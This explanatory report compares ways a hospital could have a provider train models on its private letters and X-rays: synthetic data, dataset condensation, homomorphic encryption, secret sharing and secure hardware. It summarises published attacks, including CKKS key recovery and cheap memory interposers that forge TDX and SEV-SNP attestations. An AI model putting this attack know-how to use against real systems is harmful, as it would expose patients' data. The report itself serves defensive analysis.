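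An attacker shown one canary that was in the data and one that wasn't could pick the right one up to 74% of the time for reviews and 68% for news, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who could query the generator itself was right 91% to 99.9% of the time, so a client that generates without a guarantee should at least keep the generator private. The synthetic text almost never repeated eight words in a row from a canary. The test favoured the attacker, who had four comparison models trained on nearly the same data. But 12 repetitions are plausible in a hospital, where a dialysis patient may have dozens of almost identical letters.

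### Dataset condensation

Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, proposed another way to avoid the noise. Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a small artificial one that trains a model almost as well. One version adjusts the pixels of $m$ artificial images $s_j$ until random neural networks $\psi$ give them the same average output as the $n$ real images $x_i$:

$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_m}\ \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \psi(s_j) \right\rVert^2$$

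The client would send the artificial images to an honest-but-curious server. Dong and colleagues argued that each real image has little influence on an average over thousands, so the artificial images that speed up training also protect privacy. In their tests, attackers could barely tell whether an image had been in the original set. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

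Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) found in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that Dong and colleagues' main comparison was wrong. Dong and colleagues compared condensation with keeping a random 1% of the real images. They reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for the random images and 1.06% for condensation, where 0% means guessing and 100% means always being right. But for the random images, they tested the attack only on the images kept and an equal number of others, which is much easier than testing it on the whole collection. When measured the same way as condensation, the attack advantage for the random images was 1.6%, which is within the margin of error of condensation's result.

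The corrected figure also shows that this measure gives an outsourcing client little information. Sending a random 1% of the X-rays would still score 1.6%, even though the provider would see the actual images of one patient in a hundred.

Averaging also doesn't hide individuals in a small group. Carlini and colleagues made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image in a certain class and the other with two. They could tell every time which version a model's condensed training data came from. A hospital with one or two cases of a rare disease would face the same risk.

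They also pointed out that condensation was less accurate than DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, condensation reached 59%, while DP-SGD reached 61% at $\varepsilon = 8$ on the same network and up to 66% at $\varepsilon = 2$ in earlier work. This difference matters less for outsourcing, because DP-SGD has to run on the real images. A client that doesn't want the provider to see them would have to train the model itself.

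### Picking public data instead

The provider could also train on real, public data that the client only helps to choose. *Outsourcing Training without Uploading Data via Efficient Collaborative Open-Source Sampling* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called ECOS. The provider sorts a large public collection into clusters of similar images and sends the client a numerical summary of each cluster's centre. The client counts how many of its own images are closest to each centre, adds noise, and returns the counts. The provider then draws varied examples from the clusters, taking more from those with high counts, and trains on them. The client needs only enough computing power to run a ready-made network once over its images.

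The noise is tolerable because the client reveals so little. In a test on everyday pictures in six styles, ECOS used $\varepsilon = 0.58$ and picked 3,000 public images, which people then labelled. Models trained on them averaged 86.7% accuracy. Picking public images at random, which reveals nothing about the client, gave 85.1%, and training on the client's own images gave 80.6%. On handwritten and printed digits, ECOS reached 86.4% with 5,000 images at $\varepsilon = 0.22$, and random picking reached 84.8%, but training on the client's own data would have given 94.4%.

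The two tests probably gave different results because the public collection included images in the client's own style for the pictures but not for the digits. Labels can also be a problem. When they came from a private vote based on the client's data, $\varepsilon$ rose to about 5 and average accuracy on the digits was only 69.0%.

For the pneumonia model, the hospital could look for public chest X-rays with diagnoses, and it should first check whether a random selection of them is good enough. For the letter-writing model, the public collection would need to contain letters in the hospital's style.

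## Can a provider train on data it cannot decrypt?

Putting a strong privacy guarantee on synthetic letters removes most of the hospital's specific facts. Encryption keeps all of them, since whoever holds the key can recover the letters exactly. But ordinary encryption turns a letter into random-looking numbers, and adding or multiplying them gives nonsense. With homomorphic encryption, when the provider does arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, the same arithmetic happens to the hidden ones, and only the hospital can decrypt the result.

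In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 7 and every calculation keeps only the last three digits. To encrypt the number 3, the hospital picks a random number, say 412, and a small random error, say 2, and computes

$$412 \times 7 + 2 + 100 \times 3 = 3186 \rightarrow 186$$

The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (412, 186). To decrypt it, the hospital subtracts 412 × 7 from 186, adds thousands until the answer is positive, and gets 302, which rounds to 3 hundreds. If it encrypts the number 2 with the random number 905 and the error −1, the ciphertext is (905, 534). The provider can add the two pairs to get (317, 720) without seeing the 3 or the 2. The hospital decrypts this to 501, which rounds to 5 hundreds, the sum of the two numbers.

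Without the errors, anyone who knew what one ciphertext contained could solve for the key. The errors make each equation only roughly true, and nobody knows a practical way to solve a large system of such equations when the key is long. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors. The errors also limit what the provider can calculate, because they grow with every operation. If the total error in the toy example reached 50, the hospital would round to the wrong answer.

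### How CKKS works

Chiang (2026), in *LibFHE*, calls CKKS the mainstream choice for private machine learning. Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published the scheme, which is named after them, in 2017. It works with decimals and treats the error that encryption adds as rounding error, which training can usually tolerate.

A real key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, which lets one ciphertext hold a list of numbers. The provider can add two lists or multiply them position by position. It can also rotate a list, which it needs to do to add up the numbers within it. To add up (1, 2, 3, 4), it rotates the list by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds the two lists, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). Rotating that by one place and adding again gives 10 in every position. Matrix multiplication requires many such sums, and rotations are among its slowest operations.

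A ciphertext also allows only a fixed number of multiplications in a row, called its levels. CKKS stores decimals as scaled whole numbers, so at a scale of 1,000 it stores 1.5 as 1,500 and 2.5 as 2,500. Their product is 3,750,000, which has a scale of a million. The provider divides by 1,000 to return to the original scale, which gives 3,750, or 3.75. Each such division shrinks the range of numbers the ciphertext can hold, much as if the toy scheme had lost a digit.

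When the levels run out, the provider restores them by bootstrapping. The provider runs an approximate version of the decryption formula on the ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of the key. The output is a new ciphertext of the same numbers with its levels restored, and the provider never sees the numbers. Bootstrapping is slow because the decryption formula takes many multiplications and rotations.

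### One encrypted LoRA step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, used CKKS to fine-tune a two-layer version of BERT, a language model that people use to classify text rather than write it. Each ciphertext held up to 32,768 numbers and had 12 levels after bootstrapping. One training step works like this:

1. The client turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of 768 numbers, encrypts the lists and sends them to the provider.
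2. The provider multiplies the lists by the model's frozen weights, which it holds unencrypted, and by the two thin LoRA matrices, which it holds only in encrypted form.
3. It combines information from different tokens, a process called attention, and computes the model's output and the loss.
4. It works backwards to the gradients and updates the LoRA matrices, still without decrypting anything.

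If $X$ holds the token lists and $A$ and $B$ are the LoRA matrices, the provider computes $(XA)B$ rather than $X(AB)$. Because $A$ has only two columns and $B$ only two rows, this takes 3,072 multiplications per token, while multiplying by the full product $AB$ would take 589,824.

Attention is difficult to compute on encrypted data because it relies on softmax. An ordinary model scores how relevant each token is to every other token, then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and usually a search for the largest score to keep the numbers from getting too large. A provider that can only add and multiply has to approximate each of these operations with polynomials, which uses up levels.

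FELID takes its solution from an earlier system by Rho and colleagues, who replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the lists of 64 numbers that attention compares for tokens $i$ and $j$, the weight is

$$u_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q_i - k_j \rVert^2}{16}\right)$$

Identical lists get a weight of 1, and lists at a squared distance of 16 get about 0.37. The formula contains no division by an encrypted number and no search for a maximum. The exponent is never positive, so the result stays between 0 and 1 and is easier to approximate.

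Public models use softmax, so one must be adapted to the Gaussian formula before private training starts. The change seems to do little harm. On three standard language tasks, models fine-tuned without encryption averaged about 0.754 with either formula. With LoRA, the Gaussian model scored 0.750 unencrypted and 0.746 encrypted.

### What the 650 seconds cover

Zhang and colleagues report that FELID fine-tunes the model on a single batch of 16 texts, each 128 tokens long, in 650 seconds, eight times faster than before. That time covers one forward pass, one backward pass and one update of the LoRA matrices on one Nvidia H200 data-centre processor.

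| Part of the step | Rho and colleagues' method, seconds | FELID, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations | 3,806 | 232 |
| Bootstrapping in the two passes | 1,063 | 388 |
| Other non-linear functions | 338 | 11 |
| Updating the LoRA matrices | 31 | 20 |
| Total | 5,238 | 651 |

Most of the gain comes from packing the numbers differently. FELID puts matching entries from all 16 texts side by side and spreads the columns over several ciphertexts, so the provider can often add whole ciphertexts instead of rotating numbers within one. For one group of matrix products, this cut the rotations from 102,480 to 480. FELID also uses fewer levels and bootstraps 919 times per batch, compared with 2,300 for the older method. It computes some of the non-linear functions during bootstrapping, which is why their row in the table is so small.

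Zhang and colleagues measured the 5,238 seconds by reconstructing the older method and running it with the same software library and processor as FELID. Rho and colleagues originally ran it with a proprietary library on different processors. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of the two algorithms, but it doesn't show how fast the original system would run with its own software on an H200.

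Without encryption, the same step would take about 120 billion arithmetic operations. An H200 doing ten trillion operations a second, a small part of its capacity, would finish in about 12 milliseconds. By this rough estimate, encryption makes training about 50,000 times slower.

A full training run has many batches. MRPC, one of the three test tasks, has 3,668 training examples, and five passes over them would take nearly nine days. If the hospital has 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each, a single pass would take about 37 days with the two-layer model, which can't write letters. A model with 8 billion weights would take between 9 and 57 years on one H200, depending on whether the time grows with the number of intermediate values or the number of weights. The hospital might finish within weeks if it rented a thousand processors, but it would still pay for all those years of processor time.

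### Encrypting only the large multiplications

The client can avoid most of this cost by doing the awkward parts itself. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, describe a protocol from Zama, a company that develops homomorphic encryption. They consider fully encrypted training too expensive at present for large language models, so they encrypt only the multiplications by the frozen weights. Each such layer computes

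$$y = W[x] + UDx + b$$

Here $[x]$ is the encrypted input, $W$ is the public weight matrix, and $U$ and $D$ are the LoRA matrices. The provider computes the first term. The client decrypts it, adds the other two terms, applies the next operation, such as softmax, then encrypts the result and sends it back for the next layer. Gradients go through the provider in the same way.

The client decrypts after every multiplication, so the provider never needs to bootstrap and the model can keep its ordinary softmax. The LoRA matrices never leave the client, and neither does the learning rate, because the client does the updates itself. In split learning, by contrast, the provider sees the unencrypted activations, and attackers recovered the text from them.

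The encryption works on whole numbers, so the client has to round its values before sending them. Because the client will also round each result, Frery and colleagues let the encryption error corrupt the lowest digits, which keeps the ciphertexts small. They demonstrated the protocol on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights.

The drawback is the network traffic. The published settings use 39 bits for each number sent and about 52 for each number returned. For Llama-3.2-1B, this works out at very roughly 7 megabytes per token, counting the forward and backward passes, or 70 terabytes for one pass over the hospital's ten million tokens. Transferring that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six and a half days, not counting calculation or delay. The hospital's computer would also have to encrypt, decrypt and compute attention the whole time, whereas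 with FELID the hospital could upload its data and disconnect.

### Splitting the data between providers

Secure multi-party computation usually involves much less arithmetic, but it needs more than one provider. The hospital splits every number into random shares and sends each share to a different company. Suppose there are two companies and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The hospital can split 12 into 71 and 41, which add up to 112, and split 7 into 30 and 77. A single share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the original number, no matter how much computing power its holder has.

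Addition is easy. The first company adds its shares, 71 and 30, and gets 1. The second adds 41 and 77 and gets 18. The results add up to 19, which is 12 + 7.

To multiply, the companies need a random triple $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $c = ab$, which they also hold only as shares. The hospital can prepare such triples in advance, or the companies can create them with heavier cryptography. Say that $a$ is 5, $b$ is 9 and $c$ is 45. To multiply $x = 12$ by $y = 7$, the companies reveal to each other $d = x - a = 7$ and $e = y - b = -2$. These give nothing away, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the companies use each triple only once. Then

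$$xy = c + db + ea + de = 45 + 63 - 10 - 14 = 84$$

Each company applies the formula to its own shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one of them also adds $de$. The first company's shares are 60, 20 and 33, so it gets 33 + 140 − 120 − 14 = 39. The second company's shares are 45, 89 and 12, so it gets 545 and keeps the last two digits, 45. The two results add up to 84.

Mohassel and Zhang used this approach in *SecureML* (2017) to train simple models and small neural networks with two servers. They masked whole matrices at once, so a matrix product took one exchange of messages. They also replaced curved functions with straight-line pieces. Their network reached about 93% accuracy on handwritten digits. In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (2022), Keller and Sun reached 99.2% on the same task, within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary training, in 3.5 hours. In *Piranha* (2022), Watson,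 Wagh and Popa moved the calculation to graphics processors and trained VGG, a large image network, in a little over a day.

Communication is the main overhead. Adding shares takes very little computation, but every multiplication requires an exchange between the servers, and comparing two numbers usually takes several. If a training step needed 1,000 exchanges in sequence and each took 20 milliseconds, the companies would wait 20 seconds per step, or more than two days over 10,000 steps. Putting the servers in the same building would cut the delay but make it easier for one intruder to reach both.

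Privacy depends on the two companies not colluding. If they pool their shares, they can read every letter, and the hospital would probably never find out. Many systems use three servers to speed up the calculation, but they often give each server two of the three shares, so any two servers can still recover the data. The hospital would want companies that have different owners and administrators and don't rent machines from the same cloud provider. Even then, a court or a hacker might get both sets of shares.

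Organisations have accepted such conditions for simpler calculations. *SoK*, a survey of encrypted training by Khan, Budzys and colleagues, mentions a study of pay gaps that used secure computation on the wages of 112,600 employees in greater Boston. Calculating averages takes far less communication than training a language model.

### When the provider breaks the rules

FELID assumes an honest-but-curious provider. So do most homomorphic and multi-party training systems, according to Khan and colleagues. Encryption stops the provider from reading the data, but not from changing them. In the toy scheme, a provider can raise any hidden number by 1 by adding 100 to the second number of its ciphertext. A provider could also alter encrypted weights, skip training steps or train on fewer letters. Even an honest provider can return a wrong result if a hardware fault corrupts a ciphertext, because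 it can't read the ciphertext to check.

Privacy can also fail if the provider learns what the client decrypts. Unlike the toy scheme, CKKS doesn't round off the error, so the hospital would see 3.02 instead of 3. From that figure, the provider would know that 186 minus 412 times the key ends in 302. Only four keys below 1,000 fit, and one more such result would probably identify the right one. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that this kind of attack works on real CKKS software. Zellic's *The security and pitfalls of fully homomorphic encryption* describes practical attacks that recover keys from several libraries, including SEAL, which FELID's developers used for their first version. The attacker needs slightly more power than the usual security definition allows, but a hospital could provide it by quoting an exact model output in a support request. The hospital should therefore round its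 results heavily or add fresh noise before sharing them.

Verifiable homomorphic encryption is meant to catch tampering by having the provider return a proof that it performed the agreed operations on the ciphertexts it received. The client can check the proof without repeating the work. The proof has to cover the encrypted arithmetic, which is already thousands of times larger than the original calculation. *Towards Verifiable FHE in Practice* (Thibault and Walter, 2024) reports that proving one bootstrapping operation took about 20 minutes on a large server, though checking the proof took under 10 milliseconds. That test used TFHE, a scheme with much smaller ciphertexts than FELID's. Even at 20 minutes each, proofs for the 919 bootstrapping operations in one FELID batch would take almost 13 days.

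Zama's protocol would be easier to check, because the provider only multiplies by a public matrix. The client can pick a secret list of random numbers $r$ and compute $r^{\top}W$ once. When the provider returns $Wx$, the client checks whether $r^{\top}(Wx)$ equals $(r^{\top}W)x$. For example, let the rows of $W$ be (1, 2) and (3, 4), let $x$ be (5, 6) and let $r$ be (1, 1). The correct $Wx$ is (17, 39), so $r^{\top}(Wx)$ is 17 + 39 = 56. $r^{\top}W$ is (4, 6), so $(r^{\top}W)x$ is also 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, the check takes about 4,000 multiplications, while recomputing $Wx$ would take about 4 million. Encryption error would make the two sides match only approximately, so a provider could still make very small changes undetected.

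Multi-party computation has a well-developed defence against cheating, called malicious security. The companies hold shares of every number $x$ and of a tag $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a secret number that no company knows. Suppose all arithmetic now keeps only the remainder after division by 101, and $\alpha$ is 33. The tag for 12 is then 93. A company that secretly adds 1 to its share of the 12 must also add 33 to its share of the tag to avoid detection, and it has about a 1% chance of guessing that number. Real systems use much larger numbers, so the chance is negligible.

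With this protection, one honest company is enough to detect that another has departed from the agreed program, and it can then stop the run. The hospital would get both private data and correct training, which FELID can't provide. The protection at least doubles the data to store and send, because every number has a tag, and the random triples take much more work to produce. A cheating company can still sabotage the job by forcing it to stop, and if all the companies collude, the hospital has no protection.

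### The November 2026 attack on lattices

Homomorphic encryption is secure only as long as the learning-with-errors problem stays hard. Solving it amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in very many dimensions. Efficient schemes such as CKKS use structured lattices built from polynomials so that one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, but the structure may also help an attacker.

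On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that exploits this structure, along with three papers that strengthen the case for lattice cryptography. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

Design & Reuse's *Did Anthropic break PQC?* explains that the size of a structured lattice depends on two numbers. The ring degree $n$ is the size of each polynomial block, and the rank $k$ is the number of blocks. For a fixed rank, the new attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, but cryptographers had expected the number to grow exponentially. If the exponent were simply the base-2 logarithm of $n$, raising $n$ from 256 to 65,536 would increase the number of steps from $2^{64}$ to $2^{256}$. For an attack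 that took $2^n$ steps, the same change would increase the number from $2^{256}$ to $2^{65{,}536}$. A larger degree still makes the new attack harder, but it adds much less security than people had thought.

This matters more for homomorphic encryption than for ordinary encrypted messages, because homomorphic schemes use a larger degree $n$. The new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep $n$ at 256 and add blocks for more security. FELID uses 65,536 and Zama's protocol uses 2,048. Smart's 2024 note, *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, gives 32,768 or 65,536 as typical for BGV, another homomorphic scheme. That note was about an earlier claimed attack, in which other researchers found an error within days, whereas Anthropic's result comes with a computer-checked proof.

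A panel of cryptographers examined the attack before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack's scale "galactic", meaning far too large to be practical. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need many more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, far more than the best earlier attacks. The panel expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will ever threaten real systems. Anthropic said it had found no faster attack on the main unstructured-lattice systems, and the panel counts this as evidence that those systems are secure.

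The panel gives no figure for homomorphic encryption, and there seems to be no public estimate yet. The figure for the standards can't simply be scaled up, because the range of the numbers and the size of the errors strongly affect whether an attack works, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. CKKS needs a much larger range than ML-KEM to fit its levels. Ryan sees no practical attack on deployed lattice systems, but his comparison is with degrees of 256 to 1,024.

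A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and researchers soon applied the new methods to lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, describes an attack whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Its main version applies to keys made only of zeros and ones, which some homomorphic schemes use. The constants are so enormous that the paper gives no size at which the attack would overtake existing ones, and it doesn't claim the attack is practical.

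A hospital therefore has no known reason to think anyone could decrypt its letters today, but a provider could keep the ciphertexts and wait for a better attack, as with the disguised X-rays. The hospital could ask for a scheme based on unstructured lattices, but it would lose the efficient packing that brought FELID down to 650 seconds a batch. Secret shares are safer in this respect, because no future algorithm can recover a number from a single share. If the companies use lattice encryption to create their random triples, however, someone who recorded those messages could one day recover the data too.

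## Can secure hardware keep the provider out?

Training on encrypted letters is slow because the provider has to calculate with numbers it can't read. A trusted execution environment lets the processor decrypt the letters and do ordinary arithmetic, but only inside a protected area meant to keep out the machine's owner. The letters stay encrypted on the provider's disks and in its memory chips. The hospital then has to trust the company that designed the processor.

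Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program inside what Intel calls an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a shared server. Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. NVIDIA has added a similar mode to its H100 and B200 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training.

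### A confidential training job, step by step

Suppose the hospital tunes its letter-writing model on a rented server with a protected GPU. The job would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital prepares a disk image with the operating system and the training program, and works out the hash it should produce. It encrypts its letters with a data key and uploads both the image and the encrypted letters, but keeps the key.
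2. The provider starts the image as a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the provider's software never gets, and hashes the code it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one secret, and asks for an attestation. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key. The GPU signs a report about itself.
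4. The hospital checks that the signatures come from genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips and that the measurement is the one it expected. The random number shows that the provider isn't replaying an old attestation.
5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the letters in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. If the job uses several GPUs, they also encrypt what they send each other.
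7. When training ends, the virtual machine encrypts the model with a key that the hospital holds, and the provider sends it back.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a working service that follows a similar order, although it runs a tuned model rather than training one. The user and the owner of the LoRA matrices each check the attestation, the record of how the machine started, and the connection's public key before the owner releases the key to the matrices or the user sends any text.

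### What the attestation promises

If secure hardware works as designed, the provider can't read the training data, the learning rate or the weights. The provider can still time the training steps and measure how much data moves between chips, which may reveal some of the hyperparameters.

The hospital also gets evidence that the training was done correctly, which FELID can't provide. To skip steps, the provider would have to change the training program or its settings. If the image contains both, that would change the measurement, and the hospital would withhold the data key. The program can also hash the letters and the starting model and exit if either is wrong.

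Attestation also lets the hospital check that a provider running DP-SGD adds the noise, because the code that adds it is part of the measured program.

But the measurement covers only what the processor loads at the start, so it doesn't reveal a script that the program downloads later or mistakes in the program. For example, a program can load the right LoRA matrices and then scale their contribution to zero, so the LoRA service also checks that the matrices have an effect.

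Hunt and colleagues point out that the provider can also replace a saved file with an older copy, since encryption doesn't show a file's age. If a training job crashed, the provider could restart it from an earlier checkpoint instead of the latest one. It can also stop the job.

### When the training code is secret

The steps above assume that the hospital can inspect the training program. A model-design company may want to keep its program secret. If it does, the hospital would learn from the attestation only that a program it has never seen is running, and that program could send the letters to the provider.

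Chiron puts the provider's secret code in a sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The code can read the client's data and choose the model, the hyperparameters and any preprocessing, but the sandbox controls everything that leaves. Public, standard software inside the enclave does the training. The client has to trust the sandbox and that software, and can check through attestation that both are genuine.

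The trained model might contain some of the letters, so Chiron doesn't release it either. Chiron encrypts the model with a key the provider doesn't have and puts it in another enclave, where only the client can query it. This would keep the hyperparameters hidden from the hospital and the letters hidden from the provider. Hunt and colleagues tested Chiron on image classifiers. They warn that SGX can leak information through timing and memory access patterns, a weakness Chiron shares.

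*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers a harder case, in which the developer keeps the model. The paper's example is a healthcare startup that pays a hospital for access to its data. The trained model has to leave the protected machine, so a dishonest developer could extract patient records by writing code that hides them in the weights.

DLBox, their system, lets the developer's code train only in ways that treat all examples alike. It has three rules:

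- The code must apply the same alterations, such as random flips of an image, to every example.
- It must compute every gradient from the same loss formula.
- It may change the weights only by combining those gradients.

Code that copies a patient's record directly into the weights would break the last rule. On an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, enforcing the rules made training 4% slower on average, and DLBox stopped three known kinds of attack. Hur and colleagues argue that no set of rules could stop all leakage, because a model that has learned anything useful from the data must contain information about it.

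### Using an ordinary GPU

Many GPUs have no protected mode. PriPTune, a 2026 design covered in Noor, Rafee and colleagues' *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), splits LoRA fine-tuning between a protected processor and an ordinary GPU. LoRA suits this split because a public model's frozen weights are large but not secret, so they can go on the GPU, and the matrices trained on the hospital's letters are small enough for the slower protected processor.

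The idea resembles Zama's protocol, except that the protected processor does the client's part. The processor sits next to the GPU, so the hospital would no longer have to exchange about 70 terabytes over the internet.

The protected processor must still hide the activations from the ordinary GPU, since a provider can turn them back into text. It can do so by adding random numbers. To multiply a secret 5 by a public weight of 3, it could add 40 and send the GPU 45. The GPU returns 135, and the processor subtracts 40 × 3 = 120 to get 15. If all arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of digits, as with secret shares, the provider learns nothing from the 45.

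However, working out the 120 takes as much effort as multiplying 5 by 3 directly. The processor can do it in advance, while idle, but that doesn't reduce the total work. Reusing the same random numbers would save effort, but the provider could then subtract one message from another and learn how the hidden values differ.

### How much slower is training?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with protection on and off, on one server with TDX and eight B200 GPUs. Training models with about 41 and 43 billion weights on all eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower with protection, and all of the slowdown came from encrypting what the GPUs sent each other. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the technology, but they also reported that running a finished model was 30% to 40% slower under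 some settings.

The single-GPU tests covered only running models, not training them. With well-chosen software, the slowdown was under 1%, or about 2% for models that needed a less efficient setting. Training on one GPU should also be slowed only a little, because the arithmetic inside the GPU is hardly affected. The main delay is about 12 microseconds for each instruction the processor sends to the GPU. A training step that took one second and needed 2,000 instructions would lose at most 0.024 seconds, or 2.4%, to this delay.

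A single GPU would be enough for the hospital. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of memory. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so one pass over the hospital's ten million tokens would need about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. This would take about 40 minutes at 200 trillion operations a second, which is a small part of the GPU's capacity. Protection would probably add about a minute, while the same pass with FELID would take years.

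Results for several GPUs vary much more. In a common set-up, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The GPUs then add up their gradients by passing them around a ring. With four GPUs, this takes six rounds of messages, and each message must be encrypted, decrypted and checked for tampering. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a training step on four protected GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as on four unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

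The much lower figure from Asad and Grunseid may reflect better encryption on the links between newer GPUs, but the two teams also used different models and divided the work differently. A client can't infer much from either result about a job spread over several servers, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. LoRA should be affected less than full training when each GPU holds a complete model, because the GPUs exchange gradients only for the small matrices.

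### Attacks through the memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the board does | What the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records traffic | Data and attestation keys from SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Data from SGX; backdoors in SEV-SNP machines |
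| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records traffic | Data and forged attestations from TDX and SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Blocks writes | Data and forged attestations from TDX; tampering with SEV-SNP |

Memory traffic is encrypted, but the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Intel explains that the first attack used this to build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to real ones. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the protected virtual machine. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Particle News.

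TDX and SEV-SNP don't check whether data in memory are up to date, and DDRop exploits this. When the board blocks a write, the processor reads the old data as if they were new. Asad and Grunseid list detecting replayed data among the protections of their TDX system, but DDRop shows that it can fail.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, for a few minutes. The attacker can then start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of the hospital's image. The processor signs the false measurement, and the hospital sends its data key to the attacker. TDX's optional mode with stronger memory checks blocks some other uses of DDRop but not this one.

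One compromised server may be enough to attack many clients. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack studied by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a different, compromised one, because the check shows which software is running but not on which machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack.

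### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers say their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack doesn't change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix, for the same reason. Arm also called physical attacks out of scope in response to Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025).

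Manufacturers of secure hardware exclude physical access from the attacks they claim to protect against. That exclusion is reasonable for a client worried about hackers abroad or other customers on the same server. It is much less reassuring for a client that wants protection from the provider, which owns the building, employs the technicians and already controls the software. Moore, a security expert quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, was surprised that the companies exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". According to the article, the manufacturers don't make these exclusions prominent, and they promote the technology for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a major threat.

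An honest provider could also be the victim of rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, or governments that demand access, as De Meulemeester and colleagues mention. KU Leuven, the university behind Battering RAM, says that attack leaves no trace, so the provider and the hospital probably wouldn't notice it.

Secure hardware protects the hospital well against an honest-but-curious provider, because such a provider wouldn't install an interposer. To guard against a malicious provider, the hospital could require its contractor to train on protected machines that a large cloud company owns. The contractor would then have no access to the building, and the cloud company would have little interest in patients' letters. As with secret shares, the two would have to work together to read the letters.

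Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious cloud operator read and change the memory of SEV-SNP machines and forge their attestations using only software. *SKYFALL*, another software attack on AMD processors, can extract data from protected virtual machines. Manufacturers can't dismiss these attacks as out of scope, and they can often fix such flaws with updates, so a client should check the firmware version in the attestation. However, SKYFALL exploited gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier family of attacks.

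### Could someone forge the signatures?

The chip digitally signs each attestation with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer certifies. Anyone who could work out the secret key from the public one could forge an attestation without access to the server.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, aren't an immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's attack on lattices, so they don't add to the doubts about homomorphic encryption.

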